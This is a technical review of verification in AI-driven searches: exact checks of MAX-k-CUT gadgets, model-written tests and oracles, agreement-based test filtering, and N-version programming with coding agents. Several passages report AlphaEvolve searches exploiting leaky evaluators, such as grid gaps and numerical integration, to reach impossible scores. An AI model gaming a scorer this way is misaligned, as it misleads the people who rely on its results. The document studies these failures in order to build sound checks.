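The exact check also has to run on the object that appears in the theorem. The four-colour search used fractional edge weights, which the team then scaled and rounded to whole numbers between 1 and 1,429. Rounding changes the score a little, so checking the unrounded gadget would not have been enough. Because the rounded weights are integers, the checking program only adds integers and introduces no further rounding error.

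Brute force confirms a gadget's numbers, but deriving the theorem from them takes a separate argument, which people wrote and proved. The fast verifier and the brute-force program both rely on that argument, so neither would catch an error in it. Nagda and colleagues thank Uri Feige for finding an error of this type in an earlier version of another proof in the paper, about random graphs, where no gadget check could have caught it.

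### Loopholes between the sample points

A gadget has finitely many colourings, but many mathematical conditions must hold at infinitely many points. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, and in several of them the evaluator checked such a condition only approximately.

One problem is to find the fewest triangles a graph can have at each edge density. The answer is a known curve made of arcs that bulge upwards. The search supplied 100 graphs, each giving a point on or above the curve. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which the search had to minimize. But a straight line between two points on the same arc runs below the arc, where no graph can be. The search spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much area as possible, and its score beat the proven optimum.

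The team recognized the score as impossible because Alexander Razborov had already solved the problem. On an open problem, it could have looked like a discovery. Using more points would have reduced the error but not removed it, because each line would still run below its arc. The team fixed the scorer by drawing a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right. A proven inequality guarantees that the true curve never rises above these lines, so no choice of points can score better than the optimum. The search then converged to the right curve.

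In the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried, the score depended on an integral that the evaluator computed numerically. The search always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and scored impossibly high. They would now allow only step functions with fixed step sizes, because a finite sum gives their integrals exactly.

### Why a finer grid has the same flaw

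A small example shows why the final verifier should not simply be a stricter version of the screen. Suppose that a candidate is a function that must not be negative anywhere between 0 and 1. The screen tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, and the final verifier uses a grid ten times as fine, with a spacing of 0.001. The search proposes

f(x) = (x − 0.5002)(x − 0.5008)

This function is negative between 0.5002 and 0.5008 and nowhere else. Neither grid has a point in that interval, so the candidate passes both checks. At the nearest grid points, 0.500 and 0.501, its value is +0.00000016. A tighter tolerance doesn't help, because the tested values are positive.

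A spacing of 0.0001 would catch this candidate, but it only narrows the blind spot. If that finer grid then guides the search, (x − 0.50002)(x − 0.50008) passes in the same way.

An evaluator that has to allow small violations because of rounding can fail in a similar way. The function (x − 0.5)² − 10⁻¹⁰ is negative at 0.5, which is on all of these grids, but it passes if the tolerance is 10⁻⁹. A tolerance of 10⁻¹¹ rejects it but still accepts (x − 0.5)² − 10⁻¹². If a small violation improves the score, the search will tend to produce candidates that violate the constraint by as much as the tolerance allows.

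An exact check covers every point at once. Multiplied out, the first function is x² − 1.001x + 0.25050016. A quadratic x² + px + q is never negative if and only if p² − 4q is zero or less. Here p² − 4q is 1.002001 − 1.00200064 = 0.00000036, which is positive, so the function goes below zero somewhere. The quadratic formula shows that this happens between 0 and 1.

The arithmetic also has to be exact. If both numbers are rounded to seven significant digits, they become 1.002001, their difference is zero, and the flawed candidate passes. It would also have passed a check that used exact arithmetic but only at the grid points. The check therefore needs both a criterion that covers every point and arithmetic that preserves the sign of the difference. For polynomials of higher degree, Sturm's theorem provides a criterion that covers every point.

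Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast verifier with a slower, more reliable one on a problem where the score depends on the last place a function changes sign. Each candidate was a polynomial multiplied by a bell-shaped curve that is always positive, so only the polynomial affects the sign. The fast verifier, which they call leaky, used ordinary rounded arithmetic, and the slower one used exact fractions. For a related problem about packing spheres, they had to use extended precision and exact fractions in the verifier.

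In another problem, the team did use a finer grid as the final check. The search was for polynomials whose coefficients are all +1 or −1 and whose size stays nearly constant around a circle. The evaluator sampled points on the circle, and the team then tested the results on a denser set. This is safer than it would be for arbitrary functions, because such coefficients limit how fast the polynomial can change between neighbouring points. With a proven bound on that change, a sufficiently dense grid becomes a rigorous check, as the lines of slope 3 did for the triangles.

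### When no exact check is available

If an exact check would take too long, the search can sometimes supply evidence that is easier to check. Nagda and colleagues also looked for large graphs of a special type with a large two-colour cut. A graph with 124 vertices has too many cuts to find the best one by brute force, so they made the search return a cut together with the graph. A program then only has to check that 226 of the 248 edges cross the cut. A better cut might exist, but the theorem only needs one at least this large.

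When a verifier tolerates small errors, a theorem can also show that an exact solution exists nearby. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found 593 equal spheres that all touch a central one, one more than the previous record. The computed overlap was not exactly zero, but it was small enough (below about 10⁻²⁰) for a mathematical argument to turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one. For another problem, about spreading points evenly over a sphere, Georgiev and colleagues accepted any arrangement with an error below 10⁻⁸. They describe the results as high-precision candidates and leave to future work the proof that exact solutions lie nearby.

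Some claims cover infinitely many cases, such as a construction meant to work for an infinite class of primes. Testing a few primes cannot establish such a claim, so the final check has to be a proof. For one three-dimensional construction, Google's Deep Think model wrote a proof and Google's AlphaProof system translated it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof for four dimensions was too hard for AlphaProof, so the team checked it by hand.

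### What became of the gadgets

About a year later, *Improved NP-Hardness of Approximation for MAX-3-CUT* (Ni, 2026) used the nine-vertex gadget in a stronger theorem and confirmed its values of 18 and 16 by hand. The difficult case is when exactly two of the three variables have the same colour. Four of the helpers are then joined to vertices of both colours in use, so each leaves an edge uncut unless it takes the third colour. These four form two joined pairs, and if both vertices of a pair take the third colour, the edge between them is uncut. Each pair therefore leaves at least one edge uncut, so at least two edges remain uncut whatever the colouring. This argument replaces the check of all 19,683 colourings and shares no code with any verifier.

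Ni replaced the larger gadgets with one that has only four vertices. Three are the variables, joined in a triangle by edges of weight 1, and the fourth is a helper joined to each variable by an edge of weight 3. The gadget's best cut is 11 when exactly two variables are equal and 9 otherwise. Under the scoring rule of Nagda and colleagues, it is useless for the equation x + y + z = 1, because its best cut has the same value whether the sum is 1 or 2. Ni observed that reversing the sign of every variable turns a solution of x + y + z = 1 into a solution of x + y + z = 2. The proof can therefore treat the two kinds of equation together, so a gadget only has to detect that the sum is not 0.

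The new proof counts the nine-vertex gadget twice and uses the small one for both other equations. When the equations hold, the three cuts add up to 36 + 11 + 11 = 58. If all three gadgets receive the same colours, the total is always 54, either as 36 + 9 + 9 or as 32 + 11 + 11. The ratio 54/58 gives a hardness figure of 27/29 (about 0.931) for three colours. The previous record, set in 2012, was 16/17 (0.941), and the 55/57 (0.965) from Nagda and colleagues was higher than that. For four colours, Ni lowered the figure from 0.987 to 45/47 (0.957).

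Under Ni's direction, the AI system Claude did most of this work, including the searches and the checking programs. At least two separately written programs verified every gadget value in exact arithmetic. Programs from the same AI system might share a mistake, but the new hardness theorems also have short proofs by hand.

The four-vertex gadget is small enough to score instantly by brute force. But exact scoring would not have helped the earlier search find it, because the fast verifier and the brute-force program both applied the narrower rule, under which the gadget is worthless.

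## Tests written by the model that wrote the code

The gadget search had an exact final check because a program can count every colouring. Most programs that a search produces can't be checked exactly, so the search runs them on tests, often written by the same language model that wrote the program. If the model misread the task, its tests can repeat the misreading, and more tests from the same model may not correct it.

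### The test oracle

A test runs the program on an input and compares the output with the correct one. The part of the test that determines the correct output is called the *test oracle*. In the kernel searches, a trusted PyTorch program served as the oracle. A new program usually has no trusted version, so whoever writes the test has to work out the correct output from the specification.

Suppose a specification reads: "Parcels up to 20 kg ship free. Heavier parcels cost €5." A model takes "up to 20 kg" to mean less than 20 kg and writes a function that charges €5 for parcels of 20 kg or more. The same model then writes three quick tests for the screen and a thorough set of 1,000 tests for the final verifier, one for each whole number of kilograms from 1 to 1,000.

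| Weight | Right fee | Function's output | Expected fee in the quick tests | Expected fee in the thorough tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kg | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| 19 kg | €0 | €0 | no test | €0 |
| 20 kg | €0 | €5 | €5 | €5 |
| 21 kg | €5 | €5 | no test | €5 |
| 30 kg | €5 | €5 | €5 | €5 |

The function passes all 1,003 tests but overcharges every customer with a 20 kg parcel. Both suites test that weight, but with the wrong expected fee. A single 20 kg test by an author who had read the sentence correctly would have caught the fault.

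The usual measures of test quality do not reveal the problem. *Coverage* is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run, and here it is 100%. *Mutation testing* makes small changes to the program and counts how many of the changed versions fail at least one test. One such change turns "from 20 kg" into "above 20 kg", which repairs the function. The test at 20 kg then fails, and this counts as a caught fault even though the suite has rejected the correct program.

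### Code first, tests second

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measures how often errors propagate from code to tests.

The tasks came from the benchmarks HumanEval+ (164 Python problems), MBPP (974 short beginner's problems) and BigCodeBench (1,140 harder tasks that together use 139 software libraries). Each task has a description, a correct reference program and a set of tests. The five models were Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini.

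Each model wrote ten solutions to every task, using a setting that makes its answers vary. The researchers kept the programs that ran without crashing but gave a wrong output on at least one of the benchmark's tests. They dropped any program that failed more than half of the tests, since almost any test would catch it. If a task still had several faulty programs, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests.

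The models then wrote tests for these programs in two settings. In the first, the user asked for tests in a conversation that already contained the request for the program and the faulty program, presented as the model's own reply. In the second, a new conversation contained only the task description, as if the tests were written before the program. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference.

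Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the description alone, in a fresh conversation, detected 25%. All five models did better in the fresh conversation, by between 7.9 percentage points (Llama 3.3) and 17.7 (GPT-4.1-mini).

In another experiment, adding the faulty program to the description in the prompt lowered detection by 13.2 points on average, and replacing the description with the program lowered it by 15.1. The difference was not statistically significant. Once a model can see the code, it seems to take the expected outputs mostly from the code rather than the description.

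Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model works through what the program should do before it writes any tests, did not help. Detection was still 13.4 points lower than with the description alone, about the same loss as without the reasoning. The drop was also 13.4 points when the model questioned its own tests, and 15.5 points when it summarized the code first.

Konstantinou and colleagues also looked for simpler explanations of the gap, but the number of tests does not account for it. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 7,789 tests when it reviewed its own tests and 4,374 when it worked from the description alone, yet the larger set detected fewer faults. Coverage was above 95% whether or not the prompt included the code alongside the description. Tests written from the description detected the faulty behaviour more often than the others, even though they often triggered it less frequently. This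 suggests that the oracles explain the gap, although the experiment did not directly measure how many were correct.

Even at 25%, the tests miss three quarters of the faults. That rate may not hold in other settings, because the researchers selected hard faults and used inexpensive models. A fresh conversation only stops the model from copying its mistake out of the code. The same model still reads the same description, and every task in the set had already led to at least one faulty program. If the wording of a task misled the model once, the same wording can mislead it again. Some of the missed faults probably have a different cause, such as tests that never try the right input. Having a different model write tests from the same descriptions would help separate the two causes.

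### Faults that a test reaches but does not report

A test can run into a fault without detecting it, as the tests at 20 kg did. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) counted the two events separately in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*. A test *triggers* a fault if the faulty program and the correct one give different outputs on its input. It *detects* the fault only if its oracle also marks the faulty output as wrong.

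They used the same five models and collected 6,066 faulty programs, each exposed by fewer than a quarter of the available tests. From a pool of model-written tests for each program, they drew suites that matched the whole pool's coverage or mutation score. On average, these suites triggered 32–39% of the faults, depending on the measure, but detected only 1–2%. In more than nine out of ten cases where a suite's inputs triggered a fault, its tests did not report it.

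Hamidi and colleagues then hid the code and had the models use the task description to write new oracles for the inputs that triggered faults. Detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average. In the best case, GPT-5-mini on BigCodeBench, the tests triggered 77% of the faults and the new oracles raised detection from 1% to 29%. The gain appeared only in suites chosen by mutation score, which is odd because better oracles should also help suites chosen by coverage. This makes the average uncertain, but even in the best case most of the triggered faults went undetected.

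Coverage can still be informative when models write tests from correct code. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found moderate and sometimes strong correlations between coverage and bug detection in that setting, but coverage was a poor guide when the models had worked from buggy code. In a search, the model is working from buggy code whenever a candidate is flawed.

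Models can write good oracles when somebody tells them what the program should do. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), model-written tests detected 20 of 29 real Python bugs, while the projects' existing human-written tests detected 5. The comparison favors the models because they had seen a description of each bug and the patch that fixed it, neither of which is available in a search for new programs.

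### Tests that fail once the code is repaired

A wrong oracle can also do harm later, when someone corrects the program. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) studied this in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, using 145 past changes to the large Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They planted small faults in the changed code, one at a time, and kept the faults that the project's own tests missed but some other test could catch. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote tests from the faulty code without seeing the correct version. The researchers then ran each test on both the faulty and the correct version.

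| Result of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on the faulty code, passes on the correct code (reveals the fault) | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on the faulty code, fails on the correct code (enforces the fault) | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that enforced the fault were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed it. In one SciPy case, the planted fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the generated test asserted that it should.

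The way such tools accept tests explains part of the imbalance. A generator normally keeps a test only if it passes on the code it was given, so it rewrites or discards any test that reveals a fault. Here the model had up to six attempts to make each test pass. The revealing tests in the table were still failing after the last attempt, and an ordinary tool would have discarded them. But the acceptance rule is not the whole cause, because Konstantinou and colleagues let their models repair only tests that did not compile, and detection still fell when the models could see the code.

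Charoosaei and colleagues followed the enforcing tests through up to 49 later changes to each project. At the end, 83% to 91% still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Nearly all the others were dropped from the study because developers had rewritten the lines that contained the fault. The researchers planted the same fault again in each later version, so a test that had once matched it would be expected to keep matching it. The result mainly shows that ordinary development rarely removes such tests by accident. The projects' own tests failed on the fault at some later point in 36% of the SciPy cases, but in only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. Real bugs may behave differently from planted ones, and a stronger model might write better tests.

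In a search, a test that requires faulty behavior does more damage than a missing test because it lowers the score of any candidate that corrects the fault. A wrong label would have had the same effect in the search for MAX-k-CUT verifiers.

### When the expected outputs are right

Tests with correct expected outputs still miss a fault if none of their inputs trigger it. In LiveCodeBench, a widely used benchmark of competitive programming problems, a model generates the test inputs and a correct solution computes the outputs, so the expected outputs don't depend on the model's reading of the problem. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with its own private tests. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems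 and 40% of those to hard problems.

Ma and colleagues link such gaps in the tests to the way models make mistakes. In a two-dimensional plot of error patterns, the models' errors cluster tightly, while human programmers' errors are widely scattered. Such a plot can leave out much of the variation, so it supports the claim only weakly. If the claim is right, it matters for a search because one or two models write all the candidates, and a gap in the tests that coincides with a cluster of errors would let many flawed candidates through.

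They also found that tests made mainly from model output missed far more bugs in human-written code than in model-written code. But the solutions that failed on LeetCode were model-written, so the tests had missed many errors in model-written code too. A search whose candidates all come from models can therefore still be affected by these misses.

Adding tests of the same type brings little once their successes overlap. Write *p* for the average chance that one test exposes a given fault, *n* for the number of tests and *ρ* for the average correlation between the tests' successes. Ma and colleagues approximate the suite's chance of detecting the fault as

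P(detected) ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

The exponent is the number of independent tests the suite is equivalent to. If *p* and *ρ* are both 0.1, then 100 tests are equivalent to about nine independent ones and detect the fault with a probability of 62%. With 1,000 tests the probability is 65%, and adding more tests barely raises it further. A hundred independent tests would almost certainly detect the fault. The formula is rough, because an average correlation does not fully determine the chance that every test misses. But in their experiments with random inputs, detection did level off well below 100%.

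Their remedy, SAGA, uses human programmers' submissions. For each problem, a model analyzes ten correct human solutions to find the limits and special cases they handle. It also compares a contestant's wrong submission with their later correct one to find inputs on which the two differ. The model then writes scripts that generate such inputs, and a correct solution computes the expected outputs.

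On 101 problems that LiveCodeBench also covers, with 40 tests per problem, SAGA's tests detected 93.4% of known wrong solutions, compared with 78.9% for LiveCodeBench's. They caught every known wrong solution on 30.4% of the problems, compared with 19.6% for LiveCodeBench's. The wrong solutions came from human contestants, and SAGA learns from such mistakes, so the gain could be smaller for errors that models make. There is probably still some gain, because the tested models' scores fell by 9.6% in relative terms when SAGA's tests replaced LiveCodeBench's.

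### Stronger models and clear specifications

Newer models misread a clear specification less often, but their tests still have large gaps. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) gave coding agents detailed specifications of 165 command-line programs, but not the programs themselves, and asked for complete test suites. It then counted how many mutants the suites caught, using about 74 mutants per program, each violating one requirement.

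Claude Opus 5 did best. Its oracles were rarely wrong, since 96.1% of its tests passed on the correct program, but its suites caught only 55.5% of the mutants. GPT-6 Astra caught 50.1%, and the other four models caught less than 40%. The agents were much better at writing the programs than at testing them. GPT-6 Astra's programs, written from the same specifications, passed 92.7% of the reference tests.

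When GPT-5.6 Sol could also run the correct program while writing its tests, the share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of mutants caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Unclear wording therefore doesn't explain the low scores. Many tests left out combinations of inputs. For example, one program had to accept several files, and a mutant ignored the second. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests supplied only one file, so the mutant passed.

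Other tests had oracles that were correct but too weak. One program had to print a set-up script for a command shell called Elvish, and a mutant printed the script for a different shell. Claude Opus 5's test checked only that the script was long and mentioned certain commands, so both scripts passed.

Using models from several companies helped only a little. Claude Opus 5 alone caught 54% of all 12,130 mutants, and adding the suites from GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash raised this to 59%. Claude missed about 46% of the mutants, and the other two models each missed about 62%. If their misses had been independent, about 18% of the mutants would have escaped all three, but 41% did. Part of the gap exists because some mutants are hard for any tester to catch. The benchmark also favours subtle faults, since most of its mutants are each caught by exactly one test in the reference suite, so a suite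 would probably catch a larger share of ordinary bugs. Still, a final verifier built from a second company's tests would miss many of the same faults as the first company's tests.

### Agreement as evidence

A different approach starts from the observation that independent mistakes rarely match. If a model writes several programs and several tests separately, and most programs pass a test, the test is probably right. Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, built a system called ConVerTest on this idea, for cases where no correct program exists yet. It works as follows:

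1. A model writes outlines of tests, each with an input but no expected output.
2. The model completes each outline several times, and the system keeps the most common version.
3. Separately, the model writes several programs from the task description and revises each after answering questions about its correctness.
4. The system runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
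5. Each group's score is the number of tests it passes, multiplied by the square root of the number of programs in it. The system picks a program from the top group and discards every test that this program fails.

Taherkhani and colleagues tried three models on two sets of Python problems and counted a test as valid if it passed on the correct solution. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the share of valid tests rose in the last two steps from 51% to 90% for Gemma 3.3, a small model, and from 72% to 86% for GPT-5-mini. Across all the experiments, the system kept between 89% and 96% of the valid tests, and coverage fell by at most two points.

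The parcel example shows when the method works. Suppose a model writes ten programs and ten tests, and one test wrongly gives the fee for a 20 kg parcel as €5. Seven programs are correct and three misread the boundary. The seven correct programs pass nine tests and score 9 × √7 ≈ 23.8. The three faulty ones pass all ten and score 10 × √3 ≈ 17.3. The system picks a correct program and discards the incorrect test.

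Now suppose that seven programs misread the boundary, three are right, and the test correctly gives €0. The scores are the same as before, but the faulty programs now have the 23.8. The system picks one of them and discards the only test that would have caught the fault. The method therefore works when few programs share any one mistake, and it fails when most of them share one.

The published rates can be used to estimate how often a shared mistake got through. When the system keeps an invalid test, the chosen program passed it and the correct solution failed it, so the program and the test differ from the correct solution in the same way. Of every 1,000 tests that GPT-5-mini wrote for LBPP, a set of 161 Python problems, about 230 were invalid, and the filter kept about 140 of those. For Gemma 3.3 on BigCodeBench-Hard, about 490 in 1,000 were invalid, and the filter kept about 50 of those.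 On both sets of problems, the filter removed the largest share of invalid tests for Gemma 3.3 and the smallest for GPT-5-mini. Perhaps the weaker model makes more random slips, which voting can remove, while more of the stronger model's errors are consistent misreadings.

Taherkhani and colleagues also sorted 100 invalid tests by cause. In 19, the model had called a library function incorrectly, an error that another attempt might well avoid. In 39, it had misunderstood the logic, misread a special case or worked from an ambiguous description, and a second attempt from the same text could easily repeat the mistake. They acknowledge that agreement is misleading when several wrong outputs are consistent with one another. Having different authors write the programs may reduce that risk, but even programs that people write separately from the same specification can fail on the same inputs.

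## Programs built from one specification: the Knight–Leveson experiment and its repetition with AI

In the 1970s, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis developed *N-version programming*, a method for reliable software based on the hope that separately written programs will make different mistakes. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The versions run side by side on every input, and a voter takes the output that most of them agree on.

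How much this helps depends on how often the versions fail together. Suppose each of three versions fails on a share *p* of inputs. The vote fails when at least two of them fail on the same input. If the failures are independent, that happens with probability

P(vote fails) = 3p² − 2p³

If three versions fail independently, each with probability *p* = 0.001, a majority vote fails on about 3 inputs in a million. If all three have the same fault, the vote fails on 1,000 in a million, as a single version would. A final verifier that compares a candidate with another program written from the same specification also relies on the two failing independently.

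### The 1986 experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Engineers were already relying on it. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its flaps, and Swedish State Railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the programs disagreed.

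Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write the same Pascal program, part of an imaginary anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor by testing 15 geometric conditions, such as whether some of the points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Each run produces 241 yes-or-no results, most of them intermediate.

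Each program then had to pass a screen of 200 random test cases. The cases were different for each program, because a common set might have removed the same fault from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which they had tested much more heavily. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 results for that case was wrong.

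The programs were individually reliable, but their failures were far from independent. Six never failed, and the other 21 were right on more than 99% of the cases. (Some later summaries give 24 failing versions, but the original table lists 21.) At least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 127 such cases. The excess is about 100 standard deviations (z = 100.51). On two cases, eight programs failed.

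A common education doesn't explain this, because the shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic that makes no difference, but the specification called for comparisons of limited precision, and cosines barely change near 0 and 180 degrees, so two different angles could be treated as equal. More than one program tested whether three points lie on a line by checking only for an angle of zero, although an angle of 180 degrees also means they do. One of these programs failed on 231 cases and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

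Some parts of the problem were hard, and separate people got them wrong in similar ways. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the common faults came from unclear wording in the specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. Eckhardt and Lee, and later Littlewood and Miller, turned the idea of shared difficulty into probability models.

The 200-case screen was too small to catch most of these faults. The average program in the experiment failed on 0.07% of inputs, so it would pass 200 random cases 87% of the time. Even the worst program, which failed on almost 1%, had about a 14% chance of passing.

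### The dispute

Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph spent several years criticizing the experiment. They argued that the students had written their programs casually, with no prescribed method, that 200 acceptance test cases were too few, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which identical faults were rare.

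Knight and Leveson replied point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs failed much less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. The UCLA team counted identical faults but did not test whether its six programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Counting identical faults can miss these shared failures, because faults that look unrelated, even in different parts of the code, can cause failures on the same input. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

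Joseph objected that counting every joint failure as a failed vote is too harsh, because a vote gives a wrong answer only if most versions give the same wrong answer. The objection has some force for programs that return numbers, since two wrong answers often differ and the disagreement signals an error. But the results here were yes-or-no, and two programs that get the same result wrong must agree, so the objection has little force. Knight and Leveson reported that voting on each of the 241 results separately gave the same outcome.

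The best answer to the critics came from a NASA-led experiment in which programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions from one specification, using a method close to the one at UCLA. The versions' failures were again not independent. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) published the results as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Kelly, one of the critics, was a co-author.

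Voting improved reliability in both experiments. In the 1986 programs, the average failure rate fell from about 700 in a million for one version to about 40 in a million for three voting together. In the NASA programs, it fell from 0.6% to 0.02%. But if the 1986 versions had failed independently, the rate for three would have been about 1 in a million, so assuming independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 40.

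Such a factor matters most where nobody can measure the result. In practice, airliner rules allowed a critical system about one failure in a billion hours, but a million cases without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 3 in a million. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued that no experiment can establish independence at such low rates and that the arguments for it are too weak to justify assuming it.

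More acceptance tests might not have helped as much as the critics expected. Knight and Leveson cite a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. Their explanation is that people who write test data tend to make the same errors as programmers.

### The repetition with AI agents

Recruiting 27 programmers is expensive, but a coding agent (a language model with tools for writing and running code) can produce a version cheaply. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (June 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used 23 models in five agents: Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. Each model wrote one version each in Python, Rust and Pascal, for a total of 69.

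Of these, 48 passed a 200-case screen. Of the 21 rejected attempts, 12 produced no usable program, five produced a program that crashed immediately, and only four produced a program that gave a wrong answer. The screen therefore mostly removed programs that did not work at all. The 48 remaining programs ran on a million random cases, and their answers were checked against a new reference program in Python.

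| | 1986, students | 2026, AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Versions in the million-case campaign | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per version | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Cases on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, expected under independence | about 127 | 115.36 |
| Excess in standard deviations (z) | 100.51 | 29.20 |

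Most of the AI-written programs were better than the students', but their failures were also strongly dependent. One very bad version raised the number of joint failures expected by chance, and over half the versions had no failures, so the lower *z* does not mean that each pair of programs was more independent.

Ron and colleagues traced most of the failures to two of the 15 conditions. Both test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method finds the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. For example, a circle of radius 2 centred at (2, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), but the circle through all three has a radius of 2.5. If the permitted radius is 2.2, the points fit, but the faulty programs report that they don't.

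The specification is ambiguous about two other conditions, which concern angles. A program can measure the angle inside a corner or the one outside it. The choices are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but under the required limited-precision comparison they sometimes give different answers in very close cases. The reference used the inside angle, so versions that used the outside angle were marked wrong when their answers differed.

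Ron and colleagues conclude that the failures come from weaknesses in the specification. This explains the failures involving angles better than those involving circles. The requirement that three points fit inside a circle is clear enough, but the faulty versions still made a geometric mistake like those Knight and Leveson described. Clearer wording would remove the disagreement about angles but might not prevent that mistake.

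### What changing the language, agent and model did

Using different programming languages did little to make the versions fail on different inputs. Of the 146 pairs of failing versions written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. This makes sense if the mistake is in the geometry, because a model can write the same wrong formula in any language.

Using different agents reduced correlated failures a little. Among pairs from different agents, 87 of 158 (55%) failed on identical inputs, compared with 34 of 52 (65%) among pairs from the same agent. Pairs with no positive correlation were also more common across agents (32% compared with 12%). These differences are uncertain because all 210 pairs come from just 21 failing versions, so many pairs share a version.

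The experiment can't separate the effect of the agent from that of the model, because four of the five agents ran only their own company's models. It also has one program for each combination, so we can't tell how much two attempts by the same model would have differed. The choice of model or agent did seem to affect quality, since none of the 11 Codex versions that passed the screen failed any case.

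### Why a vote of three still helped

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 versions and took a majority vote within each group on each case. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single version to 130.99 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed.

The published totals can be reproduced exactly by assuming that a single fault caused nearly all the joint failures. Suppose 18 of the 48 versions fail on the same 419 inputs and two others both fail on a further 10. A group of three then fails on the 419 inputs whenever it contains at least two of the 18, which is true of 5,406 groups. Another 46 groups contain the other pair and fail on 10 inputs. The remaining 11,844 groups have no failures, and the mean is 130.99 failures per group, both as reported. The shared fault is almost certainly the mistake about circles, because the Rust versions made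 no other kind of error and also had 419 joint failures.

Voting can help even when the versions don't fail fully independently. It corrects any failure that affects only a minority of the versions in a group. One version failed on 10,469 cases, but on most of those the other versions were right and outvoted it. Voting helps much less when a fault is common. If a share *q* of many versions has the same fault, the chance that at least two versions in a group of three have it, and so the group does too, is 3q² − 2q³. Here 18 of the 48 versions had the fault, so *q* is 37.5% and the chance is about 32% (31% in the actual groups, which never contain the same version twice). If 60% of the versions had the fault, voting would make matters worse, because 65% of the groups would have it.

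Much of the fall from 387 to 131 is therefore due to one bad program, which contributes 218 to the single-version mean. Without it, the mean for single versions would be 173, and the mean for groups of three, calculated the same way, would be about 123. The gain is also more modest when counting programs instead of failures, since 56% of single versions never failed, compared with 68% of the groups.

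### Twelve models and 224 problems

One specification with one dominant fault is a narrow basis for advice about voting. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) reports a much broader study. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt and five attempts at each combination. The team dropped the 40.8% of solutions that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 further tests per problem, with expected outputs from human-written solutions.

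To measure overlap, they compared programs in pairs. If one program fails 4 of 10 tests and another fails 5, the average overlap by chance is 4 × 5 / 10 = 2 tests. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of the pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, 71.8% did. The calculation treats all tests within each set as equally hard, so some of the overlap arises simply because many programs fail the difficult tests. Whatever the cause, a vote among programs fails when most of them fail the same test.

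The average share of problems solved rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 with a vote of three and 0.91 with a vote of five. Nogueira and colleagues then estimated the gain voting would have produced if failures had been independent, and calculated what share of it the real votes achieved.

| Share of the possible gain achieved | Vote of three | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
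| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
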